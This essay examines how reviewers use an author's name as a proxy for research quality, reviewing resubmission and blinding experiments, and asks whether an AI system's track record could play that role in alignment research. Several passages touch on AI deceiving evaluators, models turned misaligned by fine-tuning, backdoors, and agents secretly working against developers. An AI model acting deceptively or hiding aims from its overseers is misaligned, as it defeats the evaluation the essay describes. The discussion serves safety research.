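# Author reputation as a proxy for research quality, and whether an AI system's track record can replace it

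## What an author's name tells a reviewer

Scientists often judge research partly by who wrote it. The author's name is a quality proxy, an easily seen feature that readers use to estimate quality when it is hard to judge directly. The name matters most where nobody can test the result. A good deal of AI safety research is of that kind, and AI companies have begun to ask whether AI systems could do some of that work.

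Suppose a reviewer has one free day to assess a 40-page paper. The paper argues that a certain way of training AI systems will keep them honest, even when they are far more capable than today's. No experiment can test this yet, because such systems do not exist. In a day, the reviewer can read the paper, perhaps twice, but cannot rebuild every step of the argument, look for a case the author left out, or check whether a definition on page 6 excludes the systems that would cause trouble.

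When a paper carries a respected researcher's name, the reviewer can infer that the author's earlier arguments mostly survived criticism, that the author knows the standard objections and probably tested the argument against them before submitting it, and that the author has reason to avoid careless mistakes, since colleagues would remember them. These inferences don't show that the argument is sound, but they give the reviewer some reason to trust the steps there is no time to check. The reviewer can therefore reasonably concentrate on the few steps that look new.

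The same 40 pages might be harder to judge if an AI system had written them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that people who evaluate a colleague's work often have good evidence that the colleague is mostly trying to do good research, and that such evidence may be harder to get about an AI system. He separates "output-focused" evaluation, which looks at the work, from "process-focused" evaluation, which looks at whatever produced it. Someone checking whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow the physics, or can ask about the professors' reputation and the review the book went through. Most real judgements mix the two kinds of evaluation, often without anyone noticing. In another of his examples, a police investigator believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob is unlikely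 to be able to invent a story that good. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, the reviewer of the 40 pages sees the work's apparent quality, and how well that indicates its real quality depends on what the reviewer knows about the author.

### Reviewers, editors and area chairs

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers in the same field to assess a submission before deciding whether to publish it. At a journal, an editor chooses the reviewers, reads their reports, and then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for changes. Much AI research goes instead to conferences, where the review process has more layers. At NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, reviewers bid on the papers they want to read, then check that the ones they receive are within their expertise.

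Area chairs oversee the reviewers. The *Area Chair (AC) Guidelines* for AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, tell them to recruit expert reviewers, run the discussion after the authors have replied, and recommend acceptance or rejection, using their own understanding of the paper as well as the reviews. They discuss borderline papers with a senior area chair, who, under AISTATS's *Senior Area Chair (SAC) Guidelines*, also discusses every proposed decision with the programme chairs. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) told area chairs that their judgement about how to combine the reviews "largely determines our program". So when reviewers disagree, the decision depends largely on someone who may have read the paper less closely than they did, and who has good reason to want a quick indication of whether to trust it.

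Whether a reviewer can use the author's name as a sign of quality depends on the form of review. In single-blind review, reviewers see the authors' names, but authors do not learn who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, which NeurIPS uses, neither side sees the other's names. Some journals have moved to open review, in which both sides know who the other is. A preprint is a version of a paper that its authors post publicly before review, normally with their names on it, so a reviewer who has seen it knows who wrote the anonymous submission. Preprints also reach readers without review, and those readers have to choose what to read from a long list of titles and names.

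Prestige bias occurs when reviewers judge the same paper differently because of its author's prestige. Researchers have measured it by sending out one paper under different names.

### Prestige, track record and reputation

When people call an author "respected", they don't distinguish between prestige, track record and reputation, which usually coincide. Prestige is an author's fame, awards or institution, whether or not the author earned them through reliable work. A track record is the list of the author's past results and how each turned out when someone checked it. Reputation is what a community believes about the author's reliability, based on a varying mix of prestige and track record.

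An author's reputation was a poor guide to the quality of the work in September 2018, when the mathematician Michael Atiyah announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The American Mathematical Society (AMS) recounted in *On Michael Atiyah and the Riemann Hypothesis* (2018) that Atiyah had won a Fields Medal in 1966 and shared the Abel Prize in 2004 for a theorem that carries Atiyah's name. News outlets including NBC and the *Irish Times* covered the claim.

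Specialists were considering Atiyah's recent work. In 2016 he had posted a solution to a well-known problem in differential geometry, but the argument had many gaps. In 2017 he had shown a 12-page proof of a theorem whose usual proof takes 255 pages to experts, who did not respond. The day before the lecture on the Riemann hypothesis, the mathematical physicist John Baez bet publicly that the proof would not convince experts, and gave reasons. The mathematician Steven Strogatz said he took Atiyah seriously but had a bad feeling. Within days, The Aperiodical's *Atiyah Riemann Hypothesis proof* (2018) reported that the work was not a proof, because it relied on a function with properties that many readers had concluded no function could have.

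Atiyah's case proves little on its own, and it is memorable because of how it ended. But it shows how a track record differs from a medal. The entries in a track record have dates and outcomes, so they can reveal a run of recent failures that a medal from 1966 cannot. Even so, Atiyah's record included some of the best mathematics of the century, and averaging over all of it would have made a reviewer too hopeful about the latest entry.

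The discussion below the AMS post shows what happens to an author with neither prestige nor a record. One commenter, trained in physics and chemistry, had sent a rival proof to a leading journal in June 2017 and heard nothing. The commenter could not persuade professional mathematicians to look at even the first five pages of the main section, while people all over the world read Atiyah's write-up, which was five pages in total. The rival proof was very probably wrong, since almost every claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been, but the mathematicians who declined to read it would have treated a correct proof from the same person in the same way. Another commenter objected, correctly, that an author's CV has no bearing on whether a proof is valid, but this does not help a reader decide which proof to spend time on.

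### When the name stops mattering

Reviewers can judge some work without knowing the author. Carlsmith's example is factoring. If someone claims that two prime numbers multiply to give a certain large number, anyone can check by multiplying them, and it doesn't matter whether the claim comes from a professor, a stranger or a machine.

The Riemann hypothesis itself has since become an example on a grander scale. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist who works at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. It consisted of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs so that a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certified it as correct and set out the checks:

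- The statement to be proved was already part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement, and not some easier one with the same name.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

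None of these checks required anyone to trust Alpöge or Claude, or even to understand the argument. Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the checks establish the result without explaining it.

The author's name still mattered at the start. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave two reasons why this claim differed from the false ones that appear every year: the author was a serious number theorist, and a computer could check the proof. The author's standing was a reason to look at the proof, but once the checkers had finished, only the computer check mattered. Proofs written in ordinary prose take longer to verify. Torres also reports that, on the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page human-written draft by Alessandro Masullo that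 aimed to prove a more general form of the hypothesis. Another mathematician had already spent months on the draft. Outside readers working with AI models took roughly eight hours to send Vakil reports of problems in the argument.

A task is checkable if a proof, a test, an experiment or later events can show whether the result is right. Uncheckable conceptual work consists of arguments, definitions and judgements that no available proof or experiment can settle. An uncheckable claim can become checkable in five years if a suitable proof or experiment becomes available.

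### How researchers judge work on alignment

The 40-page paper belongs to alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Carlsmith divides this research by how people evaluate it. The easiest work to evaluate is measured by a number, such as how often a model flatters its user, and the main question is whether the number improved. Next comes what Carlsmith calls "normal science", which includes both experiment and mathematics. The rest is conceptual research, which people can evaluate only by thinking about it and arguing.

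The most familiar kind of work is judged by experiment. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained language models on code with security flaws and found that the models became notably misaligned. People can disagree about why this happens, but they can repeat the training to check the result, and rival explanations predict different results in the next experiment.

Formal methods cover the parts that someone can state as a theorem. Carlsmith expects that AI systems may one day produce theorems relevant to alignment that a proof checker could verify, and he does not count such work as conceptual. A single paper can contain both kinds of work, though. In 2024, Paul Christiano and colleagues tried to define mathematically when a model can be defended against backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change its behaviour. A mathematician can check what follows from their definition, but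 no proof can show that it captures the danger people were worried about. Carlsmith thinks that much of the value of current formal work lies in getting such definitions right.

Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include early proposals for supervising AI systems by having them debate each other, a 2019 analysis by Evan Hubinger and colleagues of how training might produce a system with aims of its own, and overall safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They belong in this group because of how people have to judge them, regardless of how much imagination they took. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith leaves it out because astronomers could test its predictions. Timing also matters. Some early arguments about deceptive AI systems have become testable as systems have grown more capable, but they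 were conceptual for a reviewer who had to decide before then.

Carlsmith thinks humans have a fairly weak record of judging conceptual work, and points to persistent disagreement in philosophy, politics and forecasts of the distant future. Philosophers agree reasonably well about which papers are good, even when they disagree about the answers, but they may only be agreeing about apparent quality. A reviewer also learns little from reputation when respected authors disagree. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the alignment problem, on a disagreement with Christiano. Yudkowsky believed Christiano was honest and claimed to be honest too, but after ten years onlookers still could not work out which of them was right.

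Papers with experiments can have this problem too. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides research tasks into "crisp" ones, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, and "fuzzy" ones, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule. The worrying tasks are those that people systematically misjudge, and these also occur in experimental work. A team that attacks a model to find its weaknesses has to decide which bad behaviours to look for, how to build the test and how to interpret what the model did. The results table can be accurate even if one of those decisions was poor.

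### Why AI companies want AI systems to do this work

Carlsmith's case for automating alignment research is mostly about speed. If AI systems do most of the work of making AI more capable, while making it safe still depends on a small number of comparatively slow humans, those humans will probably not have enough time. AI companies are already acting on similar reasoning. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) noted that frontier models were helping to develop their successors, and asked whether they could help alignment researchers in the same way.

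Bowkis and colleagues sketch how such a plan might work. A company builds AI agents that can run experiments and write code, and satisfies itself that they are not secretly working against it. The agents help assemble evidence that the next generation is safe, that generation does the same for the one after, and people hand over more of the research each time. Every round ends with an overall assessment of whether the next system is safe. However many experiments support that assessment, somebody still has to make conceptual judgements about how far tests on the present system apply to a more capable one, and how much several pieces of evidence add up to when they share the same assumptions.

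Most sciences can recover from getting such judgements wrong for a while. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905 led them to abandon it. The mistake delayed physics by some decades. But an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone found the mistake, which is why Bowkis and colleagues worry so much about errors that reviewers never detect.

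Carlsmith is more hopeful, arguing that AI systems could first do a great deal of experimental work, which people can judge, and that some of this work could investigate when to trust AI systems on the rest of the research. This depends on transfer, meaning that reliability on one kind of task carries over to another. A reviewer who trusts a respected author's untestable argument because the author's testable ones held up also relies on transfer, usually without asking whether it holds.

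The first question is how much reviewers rely on an author's name rather than the paper's content. The second is whether an AI system's track record on checkable tasks could legitimately serve as evidence of the quality of its conceptual work, as a good reputation does for a human author's.

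## Experiments that change the name and keep the paper

Researchers can measure prestige bias with a resubmission study, sending an already published paper back to a journal under a different author name. The American psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci ran the most famous one. Their study is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, mainly because it had no comparison group. Two later experiments, one in orthopaedics and one in finance, included comparison groups.

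### Twelve psychology papers, sent back

The idea came from a prank on book publishers. In 1979 Chuck Ross typed up Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps*, which had won the National Book Award ten years earlier, and sent it without a title to 14 publishing houses and 13 literary agents. As Armstrong recounts in *Is Review By Peers As Fair As It Appears?* (1982), nobody recognised the book, and all of them rejected it, including its original publisher.

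Peters and Ceci (1982), in *Peer-review practices of psychological journals*, tried the same experiment on scientific journals. They chose 12 research articles by psychologists at prestigious departments, one from each of 12 well-regarded American journals. All the journals let reviewers see the authors' names. Peters and Ceci replaced the real names with invented ones and the universities with obscure institutions, most of them fictitious, such as the "Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential". They disguised the text with cosmetic changes that didn't alter the content. Then they resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier.

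Three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized the paper they were handling, which ended the test for three of the 12 papers. The other nine went through normal review, and the journals rejected eight of them. Sixteen of the 18 reviewers advised against publication, often because of "serious methodological flaws".

Experienced academics did not expect this outcome. J. Scott Armstrong, of the Wharton School, described the study to 22 professors as if it were only a proposal and asked them to predict the results. Most of the 22 were editors or associate editors of leading journals. Armstrong (1982) reported in *Barriers to Scientific Contributions* that they expected the journals to catch about two-thirds of the papers and reject 42% of the rest. They also expected reviewers to justify nearly half of those rejections by saying that the paper added nothing new, a reason no reviewer actually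 gave.

The complaints about method are the hardest part of the result to explain, because the same journals had accepted the same methods less than three years before. Perhaps the flaws were real, and the original reviewers missed or forgave them because of who the authors were. Perhaps the new reviewers were quicker to find fault with work from a place they had never heard of. Or the two sets of reviewers may have had different standards, in which case the names made no difference.

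### How often chance alone would do this

The journals in the study rejected about 80% of submissions, so rejecting eight of the nine resubmitted papers, or 89%, was close to their usual rate. Armstrong noted at the time that the acceptance rate for the resubmitted papers, 11%, was not significantly different from the usual 20%.

Suppose each of the nine papers had an 80% chance of rejection, whatever name was on it, and that the nine decisions were independent. The chance of nine rejections would be 0.8⁹, or about 13%. The chance of exactly eight would be 9 × 0.8⁸ × 0.2, or about 30%, since any one of the nine could be the paper accepted. So even if names had no effect, Peters and Ceci would have had about a 44% chance of seeing at least eight rejections.

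However, the calculation treats the nine papers as if they were a random handful from the journal's post, and they weren't. A journal's 80% includes all the weak papers that it receives. These nine had already got past the same journal's reviewers once, and if reviewing picks out good work to any degree, they should have done better than average the second time. The answer changes quickly if they should:

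| Chance of rejection for each paper, with no name effect | Chance of eight or more rejections out of nine |
|---|---|
| 80% | 44% |
| 70% | 20% |
| 60% | 7% |
| 50% | 2% |

So the argument depends on how often a journal would reject a paper it had recently accepted if the authors' names stayed the same. Nobody has measured this for the 12 journals, but research funding provides a rough guide. Boudreau's *Field Experiments in the Science of Science*, a 2026 survey of experiments on peer review, describes a 1981 study by Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon. They had new experts score 150 grant proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on, half of them funded. The new scores would have reversed the funding decision for between 25% and 30% of the proposals. If the two sets of decisions had been unrelated, about half would have been reversed, so the result was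 roughly midway between full agreement and no relationship.

If the psychology journals were about that consistent, they would have rejected about 40% to 48% of their own published papers on a second look, and the chance of eight or more rejections out of nine would be under 2%. But they were probably less consistent, because they relied on two reviews per paper, and two reviewers can easily both be harsh. The grant study averaged about a dozen reviews per proposal in its second round. The row of the table that applies to the journals is therefore probably somewhere in the middle, so chance alone is a poor explanation but not a ridiculous one.

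The papers might also have done worse the second time for reasons other than prejudice against the names. Boudreau estimates that 30 to 50 months had passed since the authors first submitted them, long enough for the references to look dated and the findings less fresh. If that were the main problem, though, at least some reviewers would probably have called the results old news. Boudreau also suggests that a reviewer who suspected that a paper had appeared before might have recommended rejection without making an accusation. And editors might have sent a paper from an unknown institute to different, perhaps less patient, reviewers than they would have chosen for a famous department. In that case the name would have affected the outcome, but through the editor's choice of reviewers.

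### Biased reviewers or unreliable ones

Prestige bias and unreliable reviewing can both turn an acceptance into a rejection, so it is hard to tell them apart in a study that only resubmits accepted papers under obscure names. Unreliable reviewing affects papers whoever wrote them, so it would also turn some rejections into acceptances, which a bias against obscure names would not. Peters and Ceci could not check for this because they had no rejected papers in their sample.

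Peters and Ceci had planned a second half of the study, according to Boudreau, who draws on a retrospective the two published in 2014. They would have taken manuscripts that journals had rejected under the low-status names and resubmitted them under the names of well-known authors at prestigious institutions. If those papers had then done much better, chance would have been an unlikely explanation. But editors discovered the study, institutions intervened, and the second half never took place.

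Without it, Peters and Ceci had to rely on how closely the reviewers agreed. In a passage that Largent and Snodgrass (2016) quote in *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals*, they argued that "near perfect reviewer agreement" on rejection supported the idea that the original authors had benefited from their institutions' prestige. If verdicts were mostly noise, two reviewers of the same paper should often have disagreed, but they never did. The only two favourable reports were about the same paper, which would happen only about 6% of the time if two favourable reports were distributed at random among the 18.

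The reviewers' agreement is a reasonable argument that they were reacting to something they could all see. But they could all see the paper as well as the name, so it doesn't establish that they were reacting to the name. Reviewers who reject most papers will also agree with each other on most of them, however fair they are.

Armstrong noticed that the one accepted paper had an invented author with a common name, Wade Johnston, and a real institution, the University of North Dakota. He asked nine Wharton colleagues to pick the most prestigious of the six institutions that Peters and Ceci had used, and eight chose North Dakota. Perhaps the paper was accepted because its author sounded genuine. But another of the nine papers also listed North Dakota, and its journal rejected it.

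Boudreau makes a related criticism of the invented institutions. The Tri-Valley Center for Human Potential does not sound like even a modest research university, so reviewers might reasonably have wondered whether anyone there had the training or equipment to do the work. A name and an address suggest many things at once, and an experimenter cannot change one of these impressions without changing the others. Even if the names did cause the rejections, the study compared a top department with an institution that sounded barely credible, and the effect could be much smaller for an ordinary, little-known university.

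### What the critics said, and the reply

Both *Science* and the *American Psychologist* rejected Peters and Ceci's paper before *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published it in 1982, with commentaries from researchers and editors in many fields and a reply by Peters and Ceci. In one commentary, Armstrong wrote that either scientists were "merely engaged in a game of chance" or journals had reasons for their decisions that had little to do with a paper's contribution. Armstrong thought that bias against unknown authors and institutions was the best explanation, and called for someone to repeat the study at journals that hid authors' names. This would have helped to distinguish bias from chance, because if those journals had also rejected most of the papers they had once accepted, the names could not have been the cause.

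The psychologist Robert Rosenthal recalled that while at the University of North Dakota he wrote 15 to 20 papers that no journal would accept. A few years after he moved to Harvard, mainstream journals had published most of them. He acknowledged that there were other possible explanations, but suspected that his new affiliation had played some part.

Daniel Perlman's commentary, by contrast, cited his pilot study, which had found signs that papers by authors at higher-status institutions were better than others in the same journal. If so, a reviewer who gave such authors some credit in advance might have been using real information about quality, though that doesn't settle whether the practice is fair to individual authors. Armstrong, who wanted journals to hide authors' names, acknowledged this as the only evidence against doing so.

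Many of the other objections were about ethics, because Peters and Ceci had deceived the editors and used the reviewers' time. Some editors were angry enough to withhold information that would have made the results easier to interpret. In their reply, Peters and Ceci defended the deception, explained what they thought their results could and could not support, and reported that one editor had tried to sabotage the study by warning the others.

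Martin Starr, the editor-in-chief of *Management Science*, argued in a reply to Armstrong's later article that the editors had simply chosen bad reviewers. Good reviewers would have recognised a paper from a leading journal in their own field, or would at least have known that its findings were not new. This plausibly explains why 35 editors and reviewers didn't recognise the papers. It explains their verdicts less well, because a reviewer who doesn't know the literature should, if anything, have been more impressed by the papers.

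### A fake paper with five mistakes in it

In 2016 Kanu Okike, of Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Hawaii, and colleagues published an experiment that avoided several of these problems. They wrote a fake manuscript about communication and safety during surgery, and *Clinical Orthopaedics and Related Research* sent it to 119 reviewers. Because the manuscript was new, no reviewer could have read it before, and its age was the same for all of them. The only planned difference was whether reviewers could see the authors' names and institutions, which 62 could and 57 could not (Retraction Watch, *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities*, 2016). The names belonged to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons (Henry, *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*).

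Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016) reported that 87% of the reviewers who saw the names recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who did not. The groups were small, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 33 percentage points, but a gap of zero would be surprising. The reviewers who saw the names also gave higher marks for the methods, though everyone had read the same methods section. Okike told Retraction Watch that the marks differed by about one point out of ten, and that the difference was statistically significant in seven of the eight categories.

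Okike's team had also planted five mistakes in the manuscript. One of the trial's registered hypotheses, listed in Veeva's *testing for the presence of authorship bias in peer review*, was that reviewers who saw the famous names would catch fewer of the mistakes, which would make sense if people read a respected author's work less carefully. Instead, the two groups found the same number, on average less than one of the five.

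Almost nobody found any of the mistakes, which left little room for one group to do worse than the other, so fame may have affected the reviewers' scrutiny as well as their opinion of the paper. The mistakes were meant to be subtle, and Okike thought reviewers might have been concentrating on larger issues. But reviewers miss larger errors too. In a 1998 experiment that Boudreau describes, William Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers at the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious drug trial with ten major errors, such as conclusions that the results did not support. The 203 people who returned a review missed about two-thirds of the errors.

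This is discouraging for a reader who hopes that reviewers have checked the details, no matter who the author is. It also suggests why a name might matter so much. A reviewer who has found no specific fault still has to judge how good the paper is, based only on a general impression.

Okike's experiment compared showing reviewers two eminent names with showing them none. No group saw an obscure name, so the experiment can't show whether unknown authors would have done worse than anonymous ones. It took place at a single journal, where reviewers normally saw the authors' names, and a Retraction Watch reader wondered whether the unfamiliar procedure alone might have made reviewers who saw no names stricter. Okike presented the result as a departure from earlier trials at medical journals, which had mostly found no bias from showing the names.

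### One finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a junior colleague

The most informative of these experiments used two real authors, one famous and one obscure. Vernon Smith shared the 2002 Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations by the end of 2021. Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same institute at Chapman University, had 42. They had written a finance paper together, so the experimenters could truthfully name either of them as its corresponding author, the one who deals with the journal. *Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) describes what happened when the *Journal of Behavioral and Experimental Finance* invited about 3,300 researchers to review the finance paper. Nobody had posted or presented it before, so reviewers could not look up who had written it.

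An editor's invitation to review a paper usually names the author, and researchers may be keener to review a paper by a Nobel laureate. Those who agree to review the laureate's paper may then differ from those who agree to review an unknown author's, and a gap between their verdicts could come from that difference. Huber and colleagues therefore used five groups. Three received an invitation that named no author. After they agreed to take part, one of these groups got the manuscript with Smith's name on it, one got it with Inoua's, and one got it with no name. The other two groups saw either Smith's name or Inoua's in both the invitation and the manuscript.

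The name on the invitation had a modest effect on whether researchers agreed to review. Among those who replied, 38.5% agreed when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it named nobody, and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The difference between naming Inoua and naming nobody could be due to chance. At those rates, an editor would need about 26 replies to find ten reviewers when naming Smith, and about 35 when naming Inoua.

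The effect on the verdict was much larger. These are the recommendations from the three groups whose invitations named nobody, with about 100 reviewers in each:

| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% | 19% | 38% | 21% |
| None | 48% | 28% | 22% | 2% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% | 25% | 8% | 2% |

Naming Smith instead of Inoua cut the share of reviewers who wanted to reject the paper by about 43 percentage points. Compared with naming no author, Smith's name lowered the share by about 26 points and Inoua's raised it by about 17. So roughly three-fifths of the gap came from favouring the famous author, and the rest from marking down the unknown one. The gap mattered in practice because 93% of papers that received a request for revisions in this journal's first round were later published.

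The evidence for Smith's bonus is stronger than the evidence for Inoua's penalty. Reviewers who accepted the invitation after seeing Inoua's name in it were milder than the others. Journals that show names normally do so in the invitation, so this self-selection would partly offset an unknown author's penalty. When Huber and colleagues compared those reviewers with the ones who saw no name at all, the penalty was no longer statistically significant, but Smith's bonus still was.

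Reviewers also answered six questions about the paper, including whether its information was new and whether its data supported its conclusions. Those who saw Smith's name answered all six more favourably. As in the orthopaedics experiment, the name changed how reviewers judged particular features of the same text. They can't have been trying to win Smith's favour, because the reports were anonymous, and probably few of them knew Smith personally. Huber and colleagues think reviewers assumed that someone with Smith's past achievements would have written a good paper, and read it in that light. Psychologists call this a halo effect. Heavily cited reviewers were as susceptible as the rest.

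The assumption may still have been sensible, depending on how well an author's past work predicts the quality of the next paper. Smith won the Nobel for experiments on markets, and the paper was for a journal of behavioural and experimental finance, so he had a relevant track record as well as prestige. The experiment does show that reviewers did not base their verdicts on the text alone. It can't show which group's verdict was closest to the truth, because nobody knows how good the paper was.

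Like Okike's experiment, this one is limited by its use of a single manuscript. Its more than 500 reviews give a precise estimate of how these names affected this paper, but they cover only one laureate and one junior colleague. Reviewers who saw no name were almost evenly split on whether to reject the paper, and a name can make the most difference when a paper is borderline. A brilliant or hopeless paper might have got the same verdict under either name. Smith is also exceptionally famous for an economist, and reviewers may infer more from a name than fame, such as the author's age or origin. The effect could be much smaller for a more typical gap, such as that between a respected professor and a competent newcomer. Testing this requires many papers and authors, which the organisers of WSDM, a computer science conference, had when they compared named and anonymous review in 2017.

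### When changing the institution made little difference

Some experiments of this type have found little or no effect. In 1978 Michael Mahoney and colleagues sent manuscripts to 68 volunteer reviewers, telling half of them that the work came from a prestigious university and the other half that it came from a little-known college. Largent and Snodgrass report that the institution made no significant difference to the ratings or publication recommendations. With 68 reviewers, though, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reviewers did give higher ratings to manuscripts in which the invented author cited their own earlier papers, so they may have cared more about signs of a track record than about the institution.

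A much larger null result is harder to dismiss. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, Nielsen, Baker and colleagues (2021) asked 4,147 scientists in six fields, from astronomy to public health, to rate a short abstract from their own discipline. They scored it for originality, credibility, significance and clarity, for a total between 4 and 20. The affiliation shown with the abstract was a high-status American university, a lower-status American university, or a lower-status university in another country.

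The affiliation barely changed the total. Across all six fields, any real difference was probably smaller than 0.3 of a point on that scale. The scientists also said whether they would read the full paper and whether they would choose it for a selective conference. Of 36 comparisons in all, two were statistically significant, about what chance would produce. In one of those two, political scientists were less inclined to pick the abstract for a conference when it came from the more prestigious university.

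Nielsen and colleagues give some reasons why real reviewing might differ. Nothing depended on the answers, so participants had little reason to fall back on a safe choice. They rated abstracts, and people may judge full manuscripts differently. They had also agreed to read whatever they were given, whereas a scientist may ordinarily never open a paper from a university with no reputation. An experiment that gives people the text can't detect that. Two earlier experiments that attributed the same abstract to either a rich or a poor country also produced small or inconsistent effects. In one, 899 American public health professors each rated four abstracts, and the country clearly affected only whether they would recommend one of the four to a colleague.

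The large effects came from experiments that named eminent people, and the null results from experiments that changed only a university or a country. Huber and colleagues kept the institution the same for both authors and still found a gap of 43 points, so a person's name can matter a great deal even when the affiliation doesn't change. Reviewers may learn more from the name than from the university, since a large university employs both careful and careless researchers, while a famous author is one person whose earlier papers the reviewer may have read. But the experiments also differed in their fields, in how much the reviewers had to read, and in whether a journal was waiting for the reviews, so this explanation is a guess. Nobody has yet varied the person and the university separately on the same set of papers.

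## Named and anonymous review compared across whole conferences and journals

Few papers have a Nobel laureate among their authors. To measure how much names matter for ordinary submissions, researchers have compared named and anonymous review across hundreds or thousands of real papers. Most of the effects are much smaller than in the finance experiment, and they don't always help or hurt the same authors.

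### Every other paper at the *American Economic Review*

For two years in the late 1980s, the *American Economic Review* hid the authors' names on every other paper it received, in a trial covering 1,498 papers. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) found that the journal accepted fewer of the anonymous papers and that referees were more critical of them. The size of the drop depended on the authors' university, as shown by these acceptance rates from *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?* (Uchida, 2025), which reuses Blank's figures.

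| Authors' university | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked group | 28.2% | 29.5% |
| Rest of the top 20 | 20.9% | 13.4% |
| Next group down | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Lowest-ranked group | 7.1% | 6.2% |

Hiding authors' names made little difference for universities at the top and bottom of the ranking. Authors at universities just below the top lost the most, and authors outside universities also did worse. But authors outside universities had only 274 papers, and if about half of those were reviewed anonymously, a gap of 7.5 percentage points would appear by chance roughly one time in ten.

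Peters and Ceci suspected that obscure authors were losing out because reviewers could see where they worked. Blank's trial gives that idea little support, since authors at the lowest-ranked institutions did no better when the journal hid their names. A prestigious affiliation seems to have helped most with borderline papers, in what Largent and Snodgrass call the "gray area where editorial judgment is most needed".

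The journal's board then voted to hide authors' names from all referees. Its editor, Orley Ashenfelter, thought the board did so because the form of review clearly changed which papers the journal published, even though the evidence about bias was "ambiguous". Laband quotes his explanation in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*

### Two reviewers with names and two without

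WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, had always shown reviewers the authors' names. When its organisers considered changing this for 2017, they first ran an experiment. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, divided the reviewers at random into two groups of 121. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group, though a few ended up with only three reviews. Only one group saw names and affiliations on the reviewing site, and the papers themselves were anonymous for everyone.

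Tomkins and colleagues estimated each paper's quality from its two anonymous reviews, then checked whether reviewers who saw names favoured some kinds of author more than that estimate would predict. Having a famous author multiplied the odds of a recommendation to accept by 1.63, an author from a top-50 university by 1.58, and an author from one of four big technology companies by 2.10. These estimates are rough, and for famous authors the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.05 to 2.5.

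The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose a reviewer who sees names has a 25% chance of recommending a certain paper by little-known authors. The odds are 0.25 ÷ 0.75, or 0.33. For an equally good paper with a famous author, the odds would be 0.33 × 1.63, or 0.54, and the probability would be 0.54 ÷ 1.54, or about 35%. With an author from one of the four companies, it would be about 41%. The famous-author multiplier adds far fewer percentage points for a weak paper, raising a 5% chance only to about 8%.

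These effects are substantial, but the experiments with a single manuscript found larger ones. Tomkins and colleagues converted Okike's orthopaedics result to the same scale and got a multiplier of about 3.1. In the finance experiment, Vernon Smith's name multiplied the odds of a favourable verdict by about 4.6, compared with no name. One likely reason is that the famous authors at WSDM were less famous. Tomkins and colleagues counted authors as famous if they had published at least 100 papers and had at least three accepted at earlier WSDM conferences, and 57 people qualified. Fame by this definition is partly a track record, because these authors had repeatedly satisfied the same conference's reviewers.

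The multipliers may still be too high, because two anonymous reviews are a poor measure of quality. The scores of two anonymous reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of only 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. If famous authors' papers were better in ways those two reviewers missed, the two reviewers who saw the names may have noticed, and the calculation would then attribute the effect of the papers' quality to the authors' names.

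The reviewers also helped choose which papers they reviewed. Those who saw authors' names asked to review 19.9 papers on average, against 24.9 for the others, and slightly favored papers from top universities and companies. So the two groups may have wanted their papers for different reasons. Named invitations raised the same problem in the finance experiment.

### When reviewers could not choose their papers

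Uchida avoided this problem at Cosyne, a computational neuroscience conference, by assigning the papers at random. Each of the 657 submissions for the 2020 meeting went to two reviewers who saw the authors' names and two who did not. The reviewers scored a two-page summary, not a full paper, from 1 to 10.

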